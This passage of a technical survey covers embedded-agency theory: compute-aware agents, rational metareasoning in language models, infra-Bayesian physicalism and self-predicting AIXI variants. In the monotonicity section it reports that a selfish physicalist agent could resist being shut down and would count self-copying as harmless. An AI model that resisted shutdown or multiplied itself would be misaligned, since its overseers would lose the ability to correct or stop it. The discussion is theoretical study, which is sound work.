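| Decisions per second | 12 | 3.6 |
| Average score (human = 100%) | 189% | 233% |
| Games with the higher score | 25% | 75% |

The agent learned to make decisions more often when they mattered more. In Pong, it tended to decide more often just before the ball reached its paddle, and less often after hitting it. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, its decision rate rose as the ball sped up and fell while the ball was trapped behind the wall. Early in training on Breakout, the agent played so badly that extra decisions weren't worth making, and it halved its decision rate within the first million decisions. It raised the rate again as it improved.

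This behavior is consistent with the value of computation, although the agent never calculates that value as a separate quantity. The agent also made fewer decisions when *c* was 5 or 10 times larger, and more when it was 5 or 10 times smaller.

The higher scores are harder to interpret because Compute DQN saw more of each game during training. Both agents made the same number of decisions, but Compute DQN waited longer between them, so its training covered between 262 million and 1.34 billion frames per game, compared with 200 million for DQN. Orenstein and colleagues found no clear relation between how much a game's decision rate fell and how much its score improved. They also trained a version of DQN that always made four decisions a second, which gave it 600 million frames. Compute DQN still did better on 61% of 44 games, with an average score of 225% against 202%. With Rainbow, a stronger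 learning agent, the version that controlled its computation did better on 57% of games while making about two decisions a second.

So there is strong evidence that such agents can learn to save computation, but weaker evidence that this makes them play better. Some of the improvement over DQN probably came from a slower rate and more varied experience rather than from being able to change the rate.

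The design also largely avoids the regress of metareasoning. Compute DQN chooses its action and how long to wait in the same pass through the network, so it doesn't need a separate computation to decide whether to compute. The researchers noted that more elaborate choices about computation would have to use much less computation than the agent's usual decisions, and that this computation should count against the agent if it wasn't negligible.

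Compute DQN represents almost nothing about itself beyond the cost. For each screen, its network estimates the future reward, after costs, of each combination of action and waiting time. It has no estimate of how long a decision takes, how accurate its network is, or what would happen if the processor slowed down. In the experiments, the designers chose *c*, so an overheating processor wouldn't have changed the agent's behavior unless they had raised *c*.

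Orenstein and colleagues also describe a case where the penalty for computation could come from the environment. A computer turns a solar panel towards the sun and runs on some of the panel's electricity. If its reward is the energy it exports to the grid, computation automatically reduces the reward. Such an agent could learn to think less when electricity is scarce, while still having no model of itself as a machine that consumes electricity.

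### Language models that learn when to reason

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Many models do better on difficult questions if they write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but every extra token takes computation. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, used the value of computation to train models to reason only as much as they need. They scored each chain of reasoning *z* as follows:

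$$R=\log\pi(y\mid z,x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,l(z).$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the correct answer, and π is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer. The last term is a penalty of γ for each of the $l(z)$ tokens in the chain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 without reasoning. A 100-token chain of reasoning raises the probability to 0.8, and a 60-token chain raises it to 0.6. If a chain's score is the increase in the natural log of this probability minus 0.01 per token, the long chain scores 2.08 − 1.00 = 1.08 and the short one scores 1.79 − 0.60 = 1.19. The short chain scores higher even though it raises the probability of the correct answer less.

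For each training question, the model wrote four chains of reasoning. De Sabbata and colleagues trained it on those that scored above the average for that question, and repeated the process five times. They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own successful reasoning without accounting for how much computation the reasoning took. On four sets of questions about science, common sense, mathematics and logic, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters used 23% fewer tokens per answer than with STaR (171 against 223), and one with 8 billion used 32% fewer (146 against 215). Accuracy was slightly higher for both models (50.1% against 47.4%, and 63.5% against 61.9%), but the margins of error overlapped.

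The models shortened their reasoning more on questions they could have answered without it, by up to half in the smaller model. Both models were small, so the exact reductions may not carry over to larger ones trained to reason at length, but the experiment shows that one can train a language model to reason selectively.

The model can't use this score when it answers a new question, because calculating it requires the correct answer. Instead, training makes the model tend to write more on questions that resemble those where reasoning helped. The model may represent how difficult a question is, but the method doesn't require it to represent its own abilities, or even the penalty for each token.

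Since 2025, researchers have paid more attention to self-knowledge in language models, including whether models can report on their own internal activity and whether their confidence matches their accuracy. The most explicit proposal for using self-knowledge to control reasoning is *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, which turns psychological theories of how people monitor their thinking into algorithms. It is motivated by evidence that models seldom recover after committing early to a poor approach, which lowers their accuracy by nearly 20%.

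Under MGV, a model would judge how difficult a problem is, choose a strategy and carry it out, then check the result and update its knowledge. That knowledge includes "agent variables", which are learned facts about the model's own performance. For example, if a model had found that it solves 70% of geometry problems using coordinates but only 40% using a description of the diagram, it would use coordinates on the next one. It could also give up on a problem after spending more effort than seems worthwhile given its record, but this would require a memory that the original psychological theory doesn't describe.

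This goes well beyond representing how much computation the model uses or has available, since the model would have a description of its own strengths and weaknesses. But Nick Oh and Fernand Gobet only propose MGV and report no experiments. The description also covers how well the model reasons but not what makes it reason that way. If an engineer replaced the model's weights, the old record would still list coordinates as the recommended method for geometry problems, and the new model would have to fail at some of those problems before it corrected the record.

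## Finding the agent among the computations the universe runs: 2021 onward

An agent can keep an accurate record of how well it reasons without knowing which part of the world does the reasoning. In late 2021, Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that tries to solve this problem. A physicalist agent describes the world without giving itself a special place in it, then works out where in that world, if anywhere, its own program is running.

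### Simplicity from the agent's point of view

Kosoy calls the problem that motivates the theory Cartesian privilege. AIXI prefers simple hypotheses, but its hypotheses are programs that turn its actions into its percepts, so it measures simplicity by its own inputs and outputs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that physicists instead call a theory simple when the equations for its particles or fields are simple. Equations for the color of each point on someone's retina would be extremely complicated.

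The difference matters when someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, an example Kosoy discussed with Daniel Filan in the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. One hypothesis is that physics continues as before. Another is that a constant of nature changes whenever every pixel is black. For AIXI, "every pixel is black" is a very short condition. If it adds 20 bits to the hypothesis (the numbers here are invented), the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the first, and nothing the robot sees before the towel lands can reduce that share. Many hypotheses like this can together make the robot quite unsure what a towel will do. In the language of physics, the condition would have to specify one camera out of everything in the universe and describe its sensor. If that took 2,000 bits, the second hypothesis would have about one part in 10⁶⁰² of the weight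 of the first, and the robot could ignore it.

An agent that takes its own existence for granted also can't count that existence as evidence for a theory that explains how it came to exist, as people do with evolution. Kosoy and Appel also worried that a hostile agent in another universe could simulate the robot's surroundings and make the link between the simulation and the robot's inputs very simple. The robot might then become almost certain that it was in the simulation and act as the hostile agent wanted.

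Bridge hypotheses, proposed on LessWrong, would let an agent learn how physical states produce its percepts, but each hypothesis would still need a long extra part to describe the link. A defender of AIXI can reply that the extra length hardly matters, because a thousand extra bits cause an ideal predictor to make only a limited number of mistakes, after which it predicts as well as if it had known the link from the start. But even a few mistakes can do serious harm, and Kosoy and Appel answered that practical learners may do much worse than the ideal predictor. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it enters a password of 20 binary digits. The password adds just 20 bits to the correct hypothesis, but finding it can take a million attempts.

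### Beliefs that leave probabilities open

The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel had developed earlier. As with metacognitive agents, a belief is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by its worst case.

Suppose a machine prints a long string of bits. The even-numbered bits follow a pattern that the agent could learn, and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern it can model. A Bayesian agent still has to assign each odd bit some probability of being 1, perhaps 50%. If only a third of them are 1s, its errors on the odd bits can prevent it from learning the pattern in the even ones. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a belief that includes every possible distribution for the odd bits, so it makes no claim about them and can still learn the pattern.

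This suits an agent that is too small to describe its whole world, because a partial description can still be true of the part it covers.

### The bridge transform

A physicalist hypothesis has three parts:

- Φ is a set of possible physical states. Each state covers the whole history of the universe, and each hypothesis can describe it in its own terms, such as tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields.
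- Γ is the set of all the ways one could assign outputs to programs, as in the theory of metacognitive agents.
- Θ is a joint belief about both, meaning a set of distributions over pairs (*y*, *x*), where *y* is a member of Γ and *x* is a member of Φ.

Some programs never finish. Each member of Γ gives them an output anyway, which does no harm because no observation could contradict it.

The bridge transform starts from Θ and derives which programs the universe is running. Informally, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

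To make this exact, the transform adds a third item, α, to each pair. This is the set of members of Γ that are compatible with what the physical world reveals about computations. If all the members of α agree on a program's output, the universe is running that program. If α leaves the output completely open, the universe is not running it. A distribution θ over triples (*y*, α, *x*) belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if *y* is always a member of α and if, for every function *s* from Γ to Γ,

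$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{y\in\alpha}\;(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\;\in\;\Theta.$$

Read from right to left, the formula replaces each *y* with *s(y)*, discards any triple whose new *y* is not in its α, and then deletes α from the remaining triples. The result must be in Θ. (Discarding triples can make the probabilities add up to less than 1, which Kosoy and Appel permit by letting Θ contain every smaller version of each of its distributions.) In other words, one can change the outputs of programs freely, as long as the facts that the physical world reveals stay the same.

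### A lamp and one program

Take a universe with two physical states, in which a lamp is either lit or dark, and one program *P*, which prints 0 or 1. The agent has no idea which it prints and assigns it no probability. These are three hypotheses it might have about the lamp:

| Hypothesis | Chance lamp is lit if *P* prints 1 | Chance lamp is lit if *P* prints 0 | Lowest probability that *P* is running |
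|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The lamp displays *P*'s output | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The lamp ignores *P* | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| The lamp partly depends on *P* | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Under the first hypothesis, suppose that *P* prints 0 and the lamp is dark. If the universe were not running *P*, α would contain both outputs, and changing the 0 to a 1 would give a universe in which *P* prints 1 and the lamp is dark. The hypothesis forbids this, so α can't contain both outputs, and the universe must be running *P*. Under the second hypothesis, the same change leaves the lamp's chance of being lit at 50%, which that hypothesis allows, so the universe need not be running *P*.

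The third hypothesis is a mixture in which the lamp displays *P*'s output with probability 0.6, and otherwise ignores *P* and is lit with probability 0.75. The chance that it is lit is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 if *P* prints 1, and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 if *P* prints 0, matching the table. No mixture that matches the table gives a lower probability that the lamp displays *P*'s output, so the universe runs *P* with probability at least 0.6.

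The example also shows why the theory needs sets of distributions. If the agent were certain that *P* prints 1, there would be no alternative to compare, and the transform would count *P* as running regardless of what the lamp did. According to Kosoy, an ordinary Bayesian agent would have to conclude that, more or less, the universe is running every program.

"Running" has a broad meaning here. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which restates and revises the theory, Marcus Ogren (2025) writes that 7 × 9 would be uncomputed only if nobody had ever arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. The transform therefore tests whether the world depends on a program's result, not whether a processor executes its instructions.

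### The agent as one of the programs

In the theory, the agent is another program that the universe may or may not be running. Its source code *G*, which the agent can obtain by Kleene's method, takes a history *h* and returns an action. If the universe runs *G* on *h*, the agent exists in that universe and has had the experiences that *h* records.

In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers two actions that *G* might return when given a red room as input, lifting the left hand or lifting the right hand. If the physical world would differ between these two cases, the universe is running *G* on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent doesn't need a separate rule that connects physics to its percepts.

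A hypothesis of this kind can include the anvil. Once the anvil has crushed the robot's computer, nothing in the room depends on what *G* would do next, so the universe no longer runs *G* there. The agent can derive this from what anvils generally do to circuit boards. AIXI, by contrast, needs a hypothesis with extra instructions that stop it from printing percepts.

To choose a policy π, the agent considers only the possibilities in which *G* behaves as π prescribes, and finds the worst expected loss among them:

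$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi)=\max_{\theta}\sum_{y,\alpha}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha).$$

Here θ ranges over the distributions consistent with both π and the bridge transform of the agent's prior. *L* is the agent's loss function, and the agent picks the policy with the lowest $L_{\text{pol}}$.

This is close to updateless decision theory, in which someone has to write a world program that calls the agent's code *S* in the right places. The bridge transform finds those places, but only if Θ already describes how physical states depend on *G*'s outputs. When Filan asked how much work it takes to specify that dependence, Kosoy replied that the agent would begin with a prior that allows for all sorts of dependence and narrow it down with evidence. The agent must therefore still learn how its code is linked to the world, and Kosoy and Appel had not proved that it would learn this faster than it would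 learn a bridge rule.

They also added a rule that the agent takes responsibility for its choice after a history only if the universe also ran *G* on every earlier part of that history and *G* returned the actions it records. Without this rule, the agent would have to account for cases where someone runs *G* on a false history, so it could never rely on what it remembers. The rule makes learning possible, but in the irradiated room, if radiation changes one of the robot's actions and its memory records the changed action, the robot no longer treats its later choices as its own. Alexander and colleagues' reality check has a similar weakness. Ogren acknowledges that formal guarantees for physicalist agents require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory.

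The loss *L* depends only on which programs the universe runs and what they output. A selfish agent might want the universe to run *G* on a history in which it takes a pleasant bath. An agent that wants paperclips would want the universe to run computations that simulate a physical world full of paperclips. Defining the loss this way lets agents care about things they never observe, which is hard to do with AIXI, and gives all agents the same set of facts to have preferences about. But they must also value a perfect simulation of a paperclip as much as a real one. The number of identical copies of a computation doesn't affect the loss either. Kosoy argues that nobody could count copies consistently, since a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors might count as one copy or two.

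### The monotonicity problem

When the lamp ignores *P*, the bridge transform leaves open whether the universe is running *P*, although one would expect it to rule this out. Suppose *P* prints 0 and α contains only 0. Changing the 0 to a 1 produces an output that is not in α, so the test discards the triple without detecting anything wrong with it. Kosoy explains that a more detailed description of the universe could always reveal further programs running, perhaps on a scale smaller than quantum fields.

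The agent can't usefully want a program not to run, because it judges each policy by its worst case, and in the worst case the program is running anyway. The resulting constraint, which Kosoy and Appel called the monotonicity principle, is that running more programs can never increase the agent's loss.

Suppose a selfish agent can have only two experiences, a pleasant red room and a painful green room. Its designer chooses the losses in the middle column below (again with invented numbers). The agent will behave as if they were the losses on the right, because it always allows for the worst additional experience:

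| Experiences that definitely occur | Intended loss | Effective loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red room only | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both rooms | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Neither room | 0.5 | 1 |
| Green room only | 1 | 1 |

The designer meant the agent to prefer nonexistence to a life of pain, but the agent is indifferent between them. For a selfish physicalist agent, death is always the worst outcome, and creating another copy of itself can never do harm. AIXI has nearly the opposite fault and seeks death when its rewards are negative. Kosoy and Appel noted that the principle could make a selfish agent resist being shut down.

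People don't seem to obey the principle, because they can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggested four replies. People may not be physicalist agents, since evolution gave them no reason to be. The formalism may be wrong. Someone who appears to prefer death may be assigning some probability to an afterlife, because nobody can be certain what follows death. Or perhaps we should accept the principle, however odd it seems. About a year later, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

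Changing the formalism has been the most productive response. Kosoy devised a "conservative" bridge transform, which treats a program as not running unless the hypothesis requires it to be. Roughly, it keeps only the possibilities in which as little as possible is running. If the lamp ignores *P*, then *P* isn't running under this transform. Ogren proved that the transform can produce every coherent hypothesis about which programs run, including those that rule some programs out. An agent can then prefer that a program not run, and the designer's original losses for the two rooms are acceptable.

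In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change but rejected it because it behaves badly when a hypothesis becomes more precise. Ogren gives a counterexample that also applies to the conservative transform. If the lamp is always lit and the agent knows nothing about *P*, the transform implies that the universe definitely isn't running *P*. If the agent then learns that *P* prints 1, the transform implies that the universe definitely is running *P*, since a hypothesis can't include a result that nothing has computed. Learning a fact should only rule out possibilities, but here it brings back one that the agent had ruled out. Kosoy also thinks that monotonicity still describes a limit on learning, namely that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't become confident that a program isn't.

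### Matching the agent's code

In 2015, Soares complained that nobody had defined what it means for an environment program to contain an agent. The bridge transform is one answer. An earlier one, proposed on the Alignment Forum, compares a Turing machine *A*, which represents the agent, with a Turing machine *M*, which represents the world model. A Turing machine works in steps, moving between a fixed number of internal states as it reads and writes symbols.

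In the simplest version, *M* contains *A* if one can pair the states of *A* with states of *M* so that whenever *A* can go from state *p* to state *p′*, *M* can go from the partner of *p* to the partner of *p′* while reading and writing the same symbols. Existing algorithms can check this in polynomial time. But *M* then has to run *A* from start to finish without a break, so the rest of the world stops while the agent thinks. This version therefore can't represent events that happen halfway through a decision, such as an anvil landing.

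A weaker version lets *M* take any number of other steps between the steps of *A*. A sandstorm can then advance while the rover plans, and the model can stop running the agent before the agent has finished. The proposal gives no algorithm for checking this version, though its author expected such an algorithm to take about as long as the one for the stronger version.

Both versions depend on how someone happened to write the agent's program. If an engineer rewrote a chess program for a different processor, the new version would make the same moves, but a model containing it would not count as containing the original. Accepting any machine that computes the same function as *A* would fix this, but then no algorithm could decide in every case whether the model contains the agent.

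The bridge transform uses programs' outputs instead of their code. If the agent's beliefs imply that two programs always give the same output, the universe runs one exactly when it runs the other. Whether two programs are equivalent can still be hard to discover, but it becomes a question about computations, which the agent can investigate by running them. The transform is hard to use because there are so many possible sets α. With only ten programs that each print one bit, Γ has 1,024 members, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ such sets. A usable method would have to avoid going through them all. Kosoy told Filan that the amount of computation would depend on the agent's prior, and that it was still very much an open question which priors are practical.

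### Joining physicalism with choices about computation

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists limited computation and Cartesian privilege as separate problems. Kosoy has also worked on them separately, with metacognitive agents for the first and physicalism for the second.

Kosoy told Filan that physicalism starts from an agent that can experiment on a computer. She thought that such an agent, with infra-Bayesian beliefs, was enough for a first study of logical uncertainty and self-improvement. She doubted that physicalism would add anything important to the study of agents that read each other's code. In her view, it matters for questions about the prior, such as how an agent links physics to its percepts or reasons about its own origins. This is significant evidence against the claim that every problem of embedded agency requires the agent to find itself in its world model, because she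 built a theory for doing exactly that. But she was talking about simplified models that leave out actual physics, and therefore damage to the agent.

The two theories already overlap, since a physicalist agent also has a computer on which it can run programs. Kosoy expected that, if running a program is harmless in itself, one could prove that the agent does about as well as if it had known the program's result from the start.

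A physicalist agent's loss, however, depends on which programs the universe runs, so running a program can be good or bad in itself, apart from any improvement it brings to the agent's choice. If a selfish agent simulates itself taking a pleasant bath, by its own standards it has taken the bath. An agent that cares about other people would avoid simulating someone's suffering in detail, and Ogren suggests that it would use a rough estimate instead. He adds that such caution might interfere with learning, so the agent may need permission to run any program on one trusted computer.

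In a later note on how a physicalist agent might learn, Kosoy divided the agent into three parts:

1. The Simulator runs programs and reports their outputs.
2. The Learner chooses which programs the Simulator should run, and uses the results to write a program for the Controller.
3. The Controller runs that program and deals with the outside world.

The Learner works only with the Simulator during training, and the Controller acts during deployment. The agent learns about computations and uses what it learns to plan better under its existing beliefs about physics. It doesn't try to learn which physical hypothesis is true, because a single irreversible mistake could make that impossible. Kosoy's standard requires that, as the computation available for training grows, the Learner's average loss approach that of the best choices it could have made.

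The standard ignores all side effects of the programs that the Simulator runs, including any suffering they contain. Kosoy justifies this by arguing that an agent needs unlimited experiments to learn, and usually can't run them if it has to account for the effects of each one. She also considers it fair to judge an agent by its decisions rather than by how it reached them. She thinks ignoring side effects poses little risk in training, because a Learner with no observations of the outside world is unlikely to discover how to attack it. The standard does count what the Controller's program does once it is running.

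These are sensible reasons for a first theory of learning, but a theory based on them excludes the Heating Up game, where the reward depends on how the agent reaches its decision. A physicalist agent could represent the thermometer, the computer and its own program in a single hypothesis, and so predict that a long search will destroy the prizes. An agent that met Kosoy's standard could still ignore the heat from its Simulator. The note therefore joins the two theories by leaving out the physical effects of choosing to compute.

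Kosoy now calls the theory formal computational realism, a name she considers closer to the terms academic philosophers use. She adds that one could see the theory as a rejection of physicalism, since it treats a physical theory as meaningless unless it comes with beliefs about computations. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies it to the question of what exists according to quantum theory, but describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative". In April 2025, Ogren wrote that, with monotonicity resolved, the biggest gap was the lack of a learning theory. Researchers still had to define regret for physicalist agents in a way that makes learning possible, and then prove bounds on it. He also hoped someone would find a list of properties that only one bridge transform satisfies, since the theory now has two and each lacks something the other provides.

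## Agents that predict their own actions: 2023 to 2026

AIXI has a good theory of learning, which physicalist agents still lack. Several researchers have therefore kept AIXI's way of learning but extended its hypotheses to assign probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

Let *h* be the history so far. In the scheme of Meulemans and colleagues, each hypothesis is a universe λ, and the agent's overall prediction ρ is an average over universes. The agent updates the weight *w* of each universe twice per turn, once when it acts and once when it sees the resulting percept:

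$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},\qquad w(\lambda\mid h,a,e)=w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\frac{\lambda(e\mid h,a)}{\rho(e\mid h,a)}.$$

AIXI updates only on percepts. Suppose the robot in the irradiated room thinks its circuits are equally likely to be sound or damaged by radiation. It will certainly close the valve if they are sound, but will open it half the time if they are damaged. If it finds itself opening the valve, it can conclude that its circuits are damaged. AIXI would learn nothing about its circuits from opening the valve.

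### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues took a first step in 2023 with Self-AIXI, which keeps two separate averages. One, ξ, covers possible environments, and the other, ζ, covers policies that the agent might be running. It chooses its action by

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h,a),$$

where *Q* is the expected future reward if the agent takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI looks for the best action at every future turn, but Self-AIXI looks for it only at the present turn.

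The predictions can make up for this apparent short-sightedness. Suppose a chess program has repeatedly found better moves than it would have played in the past. These moves are in its history, so ζ comes to predict that the program will keep finding better moves. The program then assigns more value to positions it would once have misplayed, and starts to aim for them.

Catt and his co-authors proved that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's behavior over time, but only under strong assumptions. One is that the policies covered by ζ include Self-AIXI's own. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the 2023 paper didn't provide a set of policies for which this holds, though reflective oracles later did. Another concerns what the agent predicts it would do after actions it never takes. Wyeth calls this assumption inscrutable and thinks it nearly amounts to assuming the conclusion.

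### One predictor for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. They examined how its predictor performs in about the simplest environment possible, where each percept copies the action before it. AIXI's predictor always learns this. Wyeth and Hutter proved that joint AIXI's predictor can fail to learn it if an adversary chooses the actions:

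1. In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had proved that there is an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before, yet Solomonoff's predictor never becomes reliably confident about the repeats. Again and again, its probability for the correct bit falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount.
2. Treat the odd bits as actions and the even bits as percepts. The predictor's probability for all the percepts so far is the product of its separate predictions, so it shrinks towards zero.
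3. AIXI's predictor gives the copying environment some positive weight, and that environment gives these percepts a probability of 1. AIXI's probability for the percepts therefore never falls below that weight.

The trouble arises because each hypothesis must predict the actions too. Suppose an agent starts with two hypotheses of equal weight. Under the "copying" hypothesis, each percept copies the action, and the actions are like coin flips. The "lucky" hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.9 to each action that occurs, but only 0.8 to the copied percept, with a 0.2 chance that the history ends there. Each turn multiplies the weight of the copying hypothesis by 0.5 and that of the lucky one by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. After ten turns, the lucky hypothesis has about 38 times as much weight, so the agent assigns a probability of only about 0.8 to the next percept copying the action. If the agent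 weighted the hypotheses by percepts alone, as AIXI does, the lucky hypothesis would have about a tenth of the weight of the copying one.

If a program could generate the actions, some other hypothesis would predict both the actions and the percepts correctly and would eventually prevail. The failure therefore requires actions that no program can generate, so it remains possible for an agent like AIXI, whose choices are uncomputable.

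Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial remedy, which is to rescale Solomonoff's probabilities so that they add up to 1. Without rescaling they can add up to less, as they do in Martin and colleagues' account of death. With it, the predictor learns every environment that involves no chance, whatever the actions. The agent's mistake in the copying environment is therefore that it keeps giving some probability to there being no further percept, not that it expects the wrong one. It is an open question whether rescaling also works in environments that involve chance. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the damaging actions, so the theorem confirms that its predictor has a weakness but not that the agent would behave badly.

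### Choosing one action and predicting the rest

In July 2025, Wyeth described an agent that avoids this problem by giving its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle. The hypotheses can then compute the agent's own policy, so it has a grain of truth about itself as well as its surroundings. He calls it self-reflective AIXI. It chooses its action by

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h,a\Big].$$

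Here ξ is a single distribution over actions and percepts, $r_i$ is the reward at time *i*, and $\gamma_i$ is the weight placed on that time. The agent chooses only its present action and predicts its later ones.

This lets it cope with action corruption. After enough visits to the irradiated room, it predicts that it will often open the valve, so it stays outside. Unlike hardened AIXI, it doesn't need to recalculate its past selections. It can also represent a dented computer, because its hypotheses include universes in which the robot chooses worse actions after the anvil lands.

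Hardened AIXI still does better than self-reflective AIXI if a fault always swaps two actions, because self-reflective AIXI selects the action it wants to happen and gets the other one. Wyeth considers this reasonable, since he thinks a decision theory should determine which action an agent wants if it has control. It may be less satisfactory in practice, for example in a robot whose wires are crossed. Wyeth's argument that the agent learns the right values also assumes that corruption gives every action a fixed chance of occurring, which he admits amounts to free exploration.

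Wyeth found that with a reflective oracle, it makes little difference whether an agent has one joint distribution or two separate ones, as Self-AIXI has. Each arrangement gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is part of the world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. But the fraction may be tiny, so the choice of arrangement can still determine what an agent does before it has much evidence.

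### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its later actions may distrust them without good reason. In an example that Wyeth credits to the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

As an invented example, suppose that reaching the other island is worth 10, staying put is worth 0 and drowning is worth −100. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, so it values jumping at 10. If self-reflective AIXI thinks there is a 10% chance that it will sink, it values jumping at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it stays put. It would jump only if it were at least about 91% sure that it would swim. It would in fact swim once in the water, because swimming is the better action there, but it never learns this because it never jumps.

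The same kind of calculation correctly kept the robot out of the irradiated room. Meulemans and colleagues define agents that plan their next *k* actions and predict the rest, and changing *k* from 1 to 2 reverses the outcome in both examples:

| Actions planned | Irradiated room | Two islands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts that it may open the valve, and stays outside | Predicts that it may sink, and stays put |
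| 2 | Plans to close the valve, and enters | Plans to swim, and jumps |

An agent that plans one action chooses correctly in the room example but not in the islands example, and planning two actions reverses these results. Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable. The ideal agent that Meulemans and colleagues define plans all its future actions and ignores its predictions of them, so it would enter the room, as the agent that plans two actions does. To handle action corruption, an agent must therefore use its predictions of its own actions when it plans, as well as include those actions in its world model.

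Wyeth tried to prove that an agent in a deterministic environment could get nearly the best possible reward if it gave a high enough probability to the hypothesis that it would go on choosing by its present method. He has since marked the theorem as broken because he had overlooked that the agent can undervalue actions it never takes. He thinks a special kind of reflective oracle might allow a repair, but he doesn't believe the theorem is true as stated.

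The islands show how it can fail. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it will follow its own policy, which is to stay put, and gives the remaining 1% to a fault that would make it jump and sink. It evaluates jumping by conditioning on having jumped, which rules out the hypothesis that it is following its policy and leaves only the fault. Jumping therefore looks like certain death, so the agent stays put, as it predicted. Raising the 99% to 99.9999% would change nothing. An agent that expects to turn right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits makes the same mistake.

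### What an agent's choice reveals about others

Meulemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, are more interested in how an agent's predictions of itself can help it predict other agents. Two AI systems may be copies of one base model, or they may have arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. In either case, what an agent finds itself doing is evidence about what the other will do. Its beliefs about itself and the rest of the world are then coupled, and the researchers measure the coupling in a universe λ by

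$$S(\lambda)=\log\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)},$$

where π is the agent's policy in that universe and ν is everything else.

Suppose an agent thinks that it and its opponent are each equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector. If it is 80% sure that the opponent is a copy of itself, the probability that both are cooperators is 0.45, compared with 0.25 if their types were independent. *S* is then log₂(0.45/0.25), or 0.85 bits. If *S* is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one that treats itself as separate from the world.

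Meulemans and colleagues proved that a prior that favors simple universes always produces some coupling. It takes about 200 bits to describe a universe with two unrelated agents of 100 bits each, but little more than 100 bits if the two agents are copies. They argue that this favors a high prior probability that others are copies. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many unrelated pairs as identical ones, which weakens the argument because the identical pairs needn't have most of the total weight.

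But a small prior probability can be enough, as their main example shows. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma over and over, with the same payoffs as in the twin version. Each cares only about the present round, so neither can be cooperating to earn a better future. Neither knows that they are identical. Each starts with probability α that the other is a copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from its prior. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects in each of the first *k* rounds if its opponent does too. After *k* rounds in which both defected, the probability that they are copies is

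$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

The probability that the other agent is a copy grows because a copy was certain to match every defection, while an unrelated opponent would have matched them all only with probability $m_k$. Cooperating gains 1 if the other agent is a copy, since both then get 2 instead of 1, and loses 1 if the other is unrelated. An agent should therefore cooperate once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

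Suppose that α is 10%, that 5% of policies always defect against a defector, and that half of the rest give up defecting in each round. (These numbers are invented.)

| Rounds of mutual defection | Policies that would have defected throughout | Probability that the other is a copy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 53% | 17% |
| 2 | 29% | 28% |
| 3 | 17% | 40% |
| 4 | 11% | 50.4% |

Both agents defect four times and then cooperate forever. If α were 4%, the probability would never rise above about 45%, and they would defect forever. The threshold in this case is 4.8%, so a small change in the prior can switch the agents from permanent cooperation to permanent defection.

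A Nash equilibrium can't explain this cooperation, because it holds the other player's choice fixed when a player considers changing its own. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, including beliefs about how the others' choices correlate with its own, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. They prove that in repeated games, agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth and assign every history a nonzero probability will come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium.

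This is a weak kind of success, since agents never test some of their beliefs. Two unrelated agents might each believe that if it defects, the other will too. They would both cooperate forever, and neither would discover that it could have got 3 by defecting. A stricter concept, the embedded equilibrium, requires all the agents to judge such deviations by one shared distribution over possible universes, such as a universe in which a designer has made them copies of each other. The theory doesn't supply this distribution, so it doesn't settle how closely an agent's choice is connected with the choices of agents that only roughly resemble it.

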